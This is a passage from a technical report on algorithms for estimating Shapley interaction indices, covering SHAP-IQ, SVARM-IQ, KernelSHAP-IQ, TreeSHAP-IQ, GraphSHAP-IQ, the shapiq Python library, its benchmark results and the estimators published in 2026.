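Calculating these indices exactly requires the value of v for every possible group of features, called a coalition. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so 20 features require 1,048,576 evaluations of the model to explain a single prediction. C03 developed three algorithms that approximate the indices for any model and two that compute them exactly for particular kinds of model.

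SHAP-IQ rearranges the definition into a single sum over all coalitions:

I(S) = Σ v(T) · γ(|T|, |T ∩ S|),

where v is measured from the output with no features visible. The weight γ depends only on the size of T and on how many members T shares with S. For a pair, it is positive if T contains both features or neither, and negative if it contains just one. Since v(T) itself does not depend on S, one evaluation of the model can update the estimates for all 190 pairs among 20 features. The older method, permutation sampling, puts the features in a random order and can update an SII score only if the group's members happen to stand next to each other. SHAP-IQ evaluates all the very small and very large coalitions, of which there are few, and samples from the rest.

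Fumagalli and colleagues proved that SHAP-IQ's estimates are unbiased and converge to the true values. With K samples, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. The method works for every index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, provided that the index's weights are known. For Faith-Shap, they are known only for the largest groups. In tests on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for SII and Shapley-Taylor, but less accurate than Faith-Shap's own regression method. On 50 artificial games with 30 features, it was also more accurate than the regression, and the researchers concluded that no method is best in all cases.

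SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by dividing the coalitions into strata, since similar coalitions tend to have similar values. For a pair, a stratum contains all coalitions that include the same members of the pair (neither, one particular feature, or both) and the same number of other features. The algorithm averages v within each stratum and then combines the averages. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum for each pair, so each evaluation again updates the estimates for all pairs.

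Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, proved that these estimates are unbiased as well. For pairwise SII, the expected squared error is at most 2/B times the sum of the variances within the sampled strata, where B is the number of evaluations left for sampling after an initial phase. In one example, an image classifier had to recognise two Labradors in a picture cut into 16 patches. An exact calculation takes 65,536 evaluations. With 5,000 (7.6%), SVARM-IQ's scores looked almost identical to the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. All patches had positive individual scores, but two patches that both showed eyes interacted negatively, since the second added little to the first. This is a single picture, but SVARM-IQ also had lower average errors for SII than its competitors over 30 to 50 runs. Its weakness is memory, since 16 features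 require 7,200 strata for pairs and 62,720 for triples.

KernelSHAP-IQ builds on a different property of the Shapley values: they are the solution to a weighted regression. Among all sets of scores that add up to v for the full group, they minimise

Σ w(|T|) · ( v(T) − Σ φᵢ )²,

where the inner sum runs over the members of T, and the weights w are highest for very small and very large coalitions. The established method KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ first does the same, then fits pairwise interactions to what the single scores leave unexplained, then triples, and so on.

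Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that the regression yields the exact SII for single features and pairs if it includes all coalitions. For larger groups, which need an extra correction term, they only conjectured this and checked it numerically. In their tests, the method was clearly more accurate than the sampling-based ones on bike rentals (12 features) and Californian house prices (8 features). It was also more accurate than SVARM-IQ for triples of words in film reviews, where it relies on the conjecture. For a house in San Francisco with a predicted price of about $454,000, latitude and longitude both had positive Shapley values. When the explanation included pairs, the contribution of latitude almost vanished and the interaction between the two took its place, which makes sense because neither coordinate alone identifies the city. Fumagalli and colleagues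 warn that poor estimates for small groups carry over to larger ones, because each step fits the remainder from the previous one.

### Exact methods for trees and graphs

TreeSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, computes interactions exactly for decision trees and ensembles of them. Each leaf of a tree depends only on the features along the path to it, and the others drop out of the calculation. The algorithm stores the sums over the remaining coalitions as the coefficients of polynomials, which it updates as it passes through the tree once. The time it takes is proportional to

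leaves × depth × C(n − 1, s − 1),

where s is the size of the groups and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 features, the last factor is 19 for pairs and 171 for triples.

TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast as a naive calculation on German credit data with 20 features. On house price data with 8 features, and so only 256 coalitions, it was not meaningfully faster. For one credit decision, the researchers computed all interactions among up to seven features and found that those among six or seven were virtually absent. Such a check can show which larger interactions an explanation can leave out. The results are exact only for one way of hiding a feature, in which the algorithm follows both branches at a split on that feature and weights them by their shares of the training data. This is close to observational removal. Interventional removal is also possible,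 but it multiplies the computation by the number of background observations.

GraphSHAP-IQ applies to graph neural networks, which process objects linked in a network, such as the atoms in a molecule. In each layer, every node receives information from its direct neighbours, so after two layers a node's state can depend only on nodes at most two steps away. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the network combines the final states linearly, a group of nodes can have a pure interaction only if some node's final state can depend on every node in the group. The algorithm evaluates only those groups.

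For a molecule with 30 atoms, this took 7,693 evaluations instead of about 1.07 billion. The network had classified the molecule as likely to cause mutations, and the scores highlighted the bonds in its nitrogen dioxide groups, a known cause of mutations. In a benzene molecule, the largest positive interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring, which a list of pairwise interactions could not have shown directly.

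The speed-up shrinks as additional layers extend the reach of each node. On the dataset of mutation-causing molecules, it fell from a factor of about 100,000 with one layer to about 100 with three. For very dense graphs or deep networks, Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximate version that leaves out interactions above a chosen size. The exact method also depends on the final step being linear. When they replaced that step with a small neural network, interactions appeared between atoms beyond each other's reach, and the exact method no longer applied.

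### From fixed models to changing ones

TRR 318 lists all five algorithms among C03's publications, but each explains a fixed model. They can still help to explain a change because the interactions are linear, so the interactions of the difference between two models equal the differences between their interactions. A user could therefore compute the scores for the old and the new model and subtract. For the two credit models at the start, neither Shapley value changes, while the order-2 decomposition changes by −0.5 for the job, −0.5 for income and +1 for the pair. C03's first method, which reports changes in PFI after a drift alarm, could in principle report such differences instead.

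The comparison is meaningful only if both explanations use the same index and the same way of hiding features. Fumagalli and colleagues showed that under observational removal, even an additive model has interactions if its features are correlated. A change in that correlation would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. Interventional removal assigns no interactions to an additive model, which is another reason to prefer it for explaining changes in a model.

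Updating interactions with every observation is harder. The iSAGE paper left the problem open in 2023. A year later, Muschalik and colleagues defined incremental MAGE for both single features and groups, and suggested that methods for estimating Shapley interactions could fit into it, but they gave no algorithm and ran no experiments. A direct approach would compute a discrete derivative of the loss for each new observation and smooth it with the parameter α. Each pair of features needs the loss for four coalitions, so 20 features would require up to 760 loss calculations per observation. SHAP-IQ's single sum would need far fewer because all pairs could share the same coalitions, but each estimate would be noisier.

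No implementation for streams seems to have followed. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026), which explains the results of database queries on streams, names iPFI, iSAGE and DeltaSHAP as related methods. DeltaSHAP, from 2025, attributes changes in predictions over time, for example in patient monitoring. The paper describes none of the three as measuring interactions, but its review of related methods is brief and could easily have missed one that does.

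## What does the shapiq library offer, and how well do its methods perform?

C03 collected most of its algorithms for Shapley interactions in shapiq, an open-source Python library. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in the paper *shapiq*. That version contained SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and TreeSHAP-IQ, and methods by other groups. Muschalik and Fumagalli credit the TRR 318 grant in the paper, so the library counts as C03's work. Two co-authors, Hubert Baniecki from Warsaw and Patrick Kolpaczki from Paderborn, had other funding.

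shapiq extends shap, a well-known package that computes Shapley values for single features. In 2024, shap offered interactions only for pairs of features in tree-based models, and with only one index. shapiq had seven algorithms for approximating interactions and another seven for Shapley values, and it could compute 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small problems. Its players need not be features. They can also be training examples or the members of an ensemble.

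The latest version of *shapiq* on PyPI is 1.8.0, released on 20 October 2026. The main additions of the past year are estimators that first learn a simple copy of the model's behaviour, faster algorithms for trees, and explainers for nearest-neighbour models and support vector machines. Until May 2026, the library's main explainers included pairwise interactions by default. They now return plain Shapley values unless the user asks for interactions.

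### One prediction, step by step

An example on the PyPI page explains a random forest that predicts Californian house prices from eight features, in units of $100,000. The forest's average prediction is 2.07, or about $207,000. The library explains the prediction for one district in four steps:

1. A "game" takes a set of features and returns a number. For the set {income, latitude}, it keeps the district's own values for these two, fills in the other six from other districts, and averages the forest's predictions. This is interventional removal.
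2. An approximator chooses which sets to evaluate and turns the results into scores. The example allows 256 evaluations. Eight features form exactly 256 sets, so the library evaluates them all and the scores are exact for this game.
3. The explainer, which connects the game to the approximator, returns k-SII scores for all groups of up to four features. There are 162 of them, and they add up to the difference between this district's prediction and 2.07. Income alone adds 1.70, and latitude alone subtracts 0.56. Income and latitude together add another 0.45, while the group of income, house age and household size subtracts 0.36.
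4. A plot presents the scores, for instance as a network in which each point is a feature and thicker lines mark stronger pairwise interactions.

For trees, the library can skip the first two steps. It used to do so with TreeSHAP-IQ, which became numerically unstable at around 28 different features on one path through a tree. In August 2026 the developers made QuadratureTreeSHAP, credited on PyPI to Wettenstein, Li and others, the default instead. The new algorithm avoids the instability and computes interactions more than 100 times as fast.

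### The 2024 benchmark

To compare approximations with exact answers, Muschalik and colleagues built 100 benchmark games from 11 applications and a family of artificial games. For games with up to 16 players, they evaluated every coalition, up to 65,536 per game, and published the results for 2,042 individual cases. For larger games, with up to 50 players, they used trees and artificial games whose exact scores can be calculated efficiently.

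They compared the estimators by mean squared error, mean absolute error and Precision@5, the share of the five largest true scores that are also among the five largest estimated scores. An estimator can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, one that doubled every score would have a perfect Precision@5 but a large squared error.

No method was best everywhere. Two families led, each in different applications:

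| Application | Players | Value of a group | Best estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one prediction | Features | Model output | Regression |
| Explaining uncertainty | Features | Entropy of the prediction | Regression |
| Feature importance without labels | Features | Shared information | Regression |
| Valuing training data | Single examples or subsets | Performance after retraining | Stratified |
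| Selecting an ensemble | Simple models | Performance of the ensemble | Stratified |

The regression family includes KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-IQ, and the stratified family consists of SVARM and SVARM-IQ. Muschalik and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effect of group size. A model trained on ten examples usually does better than one trained on two, whichever examples they are. Stratified methods benefit from this because they average over groups of equal size. A single prediction, however, can jump when one particular feature appears. Regression methods also lost accuracy when interactions among many players dominated, as in data valuation. SHAP-IQ, which had done well in some of C03's earlier tests, was only moderately accurate here.

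The benchmark covers many applications, but 76 of its 100 games use one of three tabular datasets: census incomes, bike rentals and Californian house prices. The table is a reasonable first guide to choosing an estimator, but the ranking could differ on other data.

### What interactions add

In the same study, the researchers measured how well the scores reproduce a game. They predicted the value of each group by adding up the scores of its members and, where available, of the interactions among them. They rated these predictions with a weighted R², which is 1 for a perfect reproduction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Shapley values alone reached 0.66 for an image classifier, 0.36 for a predicted house price, −0.08 for the value of subsets of training data, and −1.62 for the overall loss of a house price model. R² can be negative here because Shapley values have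 to add up to the value of the full group, even if they then fit smaller groups badly.

Adding pairwise interactions greatly improved the fit. Including larger groups generally improved it further, but only Faith-Shap, which optimises this kind of fit, improved reliably with each increase in group size. With k-SII and Shapley-Taylor, adding larger groups can make the explanation less faithful.

In data valuation, interactions can reveal redundancy. Two nearly identical subsets of the training data share the credit for what either could achieve alone, so their Shapley values could make both look mediocre. A negative interaction between them shows that each is good on its own and that a buyer needs only one.

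A second use concerns CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In 2025, Baniecki, the C03 researchers and Przemyslaw Biecek treated image patches and words as players. If the caption mentions a dog and a ball, a score for the word "dog" shows that the word matters, and a pairwise interaction between the word and a patch can show which part of the picture it matches. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task as a test, with Banzhaf interactions, which weight all coalitions equally, whereas Shapley interactions weight them by size.

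The CLIP games have about 60 to 72 players, and so up to 2,556 pairs. CLIP processes the image and the text separately, so the 2025 method can process each partly hidden image and each partly hidden text once, then combine any image with any text. With the smaller of two CLIP variants, 1,000 runs of the model produced about 279,000 values of the game.

Members of C03 have also co-written studies that apply Shapley interactions to metaphors in language-model inference, to prompts for detecting social bias, and, in HyperSHAP, to hyperparameters, which are the settings of a learning algorithm.

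### The estimators of 2026

C03's earlier estimators left a choice between speed and accuracy. Thies and colleagues, who include Fumagalli, Muschalik and Hüllermeier, describe SHAP-IQ as fast but inaccurate, and KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but in need of impractically many evaluations. Their new method, ProxySHAP, evaluates the game v on a sample of coalitions and trains an ensemble of decision trees, the proxy v̂, to predict the results. It then computes the proxy's interactions exactly. Because interactions are linear,

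φ(v) = φ(v̂) + φ(v − v̂),

so the method can also estimate the interactions in the proxy's errors and add them as a correction.

On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and SHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairwise interactions on some datasets with 33 to 36 features, given enough evaluations. On the CLIP task, ProxySHAP without the correction gave more faithful explanations than the original regression method in the same computing time.

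The correction does not always help. For groups of up to k players among n, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 60 players, nᵏ⁻¹ is 60 for pairs and 3,600 for triples. In the experiments, the correction improved scores for pairs with up to 90 features when the sample was large, but it made scores for triples worse beyond about 30 features.

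Two features of the tests favour ProxySHAP. First, in 24 of the 54 datasets, including every tabular one with more than 25 features, the model to be explained was an ensemble of boosted trees, which a tree-based proxy can imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persists for neural networks. Second, they compared it with ProxySPEX, an independent method by Butler and others that extracts interactions from a tree proxy differently, but ran ProxySPEX with the same standard proxy as ProxySHAP instead of the tuned one that shapiq normally gives it. This isolates the difference in extraction but may understate how well ProxySPEX does in ordinary use. In this comparison, ProxySHAP was mostly more accurate, and its extraction step was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast in nearly all cases.

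Other new estimators use interactions only as a means to more accurate Shapley values. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression and then divide each group's coefficient equally among its members:

φᵢ = βᵢ + Σ β_S / |S|,

where the sum runs over the groups S that contain feature i. In tests on 15 games, the version with groups of up to three was the most accurate on several datasets with 8 to 30 features. It needs at least as many evaluations as coefficients, which means 4,525 for 30 features and 171,801 for 101. The researchers allowed at most 20,000, so in games with 60 or more features they could include only a few triples, and the gains were modest.

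Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that if KernelSHAP pairs each coalition it samples with its complement (the players left out), it gives exactly the same Shapley value estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs, provided there are enough samples to fit the pairs. Users who already sample this way gain nothing from adding pairwise terms, so they have to include triples to see an improvement.

The odd estimator, OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and others (2026), builds on a related property. Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. For the two-feature credit models of the previous section,

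φ(job) = ½ · ( [v(both) − v(neither)] + [v(job) − v(income)] ).

In all of those models, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so their Shapley values are all 0.5. OddSHAP therefore fits only the components of a game that change sign when a coalition is swapped with its complement. It first uses a tree model to select the components that matter. OddSHAP cannot return interactions because it discards part of the information that distinguishes the credit models.

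ShaplEIG, by Rundel and others (2026), is designed for games in which each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. It chooses the next coalition to evaluate based on how much information that coalition is expected to provide about the Shapley values.

ProxySHAP and PolySHAP credit a new TRR 318 grant from 2026, though PolySHAP's other two authors, R. Teal Witter and Christopher Musco, work at American institutions outside the centre. Witter and Musco earlier developed LeverageSHAP without C03, and it is now recommended on PyPI as a direct replacement for KernelSHAP.

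### What a low error leaves open

All these comparisons measure how accurately an estimator computes a game's scores, so they cannot detect a mistake in translating the model into the game. In August 2026, shapiq's developers fixed such a mistake for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. XGBoost rounds its inputs before comparing them with a tree's thresholds, but shapiq did not. In the models the developers measured, shapiq put about half of the cases in a different leaf from XGBoost in at least one tree, so it could compute the scores exactly and still explain a prediction that the model had not made.

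Accurate scores may also fail to help users, and mean squared error and R² do not measure whether they help. In the house price example, latitude alone lowers the prediction, latitude and income together raise it, and there are 160 other scores. A person who wants to know why the estimate is high may learn more from the single figure for income. Muschalik and colleagues warn of information overload and of misreadings when users pick the wrong index, and say that wider adoption may require evaluation with people. An experiment could, for example, show participants either Shapley values or interactions and test how well each group predicts the model's output for new cases.

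shapiq also lacks support for data streams, an important function for C03's original question. Neither the 2024 paper nor the release notes from July 2025 to October 2026 describe any such support. The incremental methods are in a separate package, iXAI, and shapiq users with a changing model have to compute a new explanation after each update.

The library can, however, subtract one set of scores from another, so a user can compare an old and a new model. Since October 2025, it has only issued a warning if the two sets use different indices, even though the comparison is then meaningless. If the scores are estimates, their difference includes the errors of both explanations, which can hide a small change. A user could avoid this by defining the game as the difference between the two models' predictions and estimating its interactions directly. None of the 100 benchmark games is of this kind,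 so it is unknown which estimator would do best.
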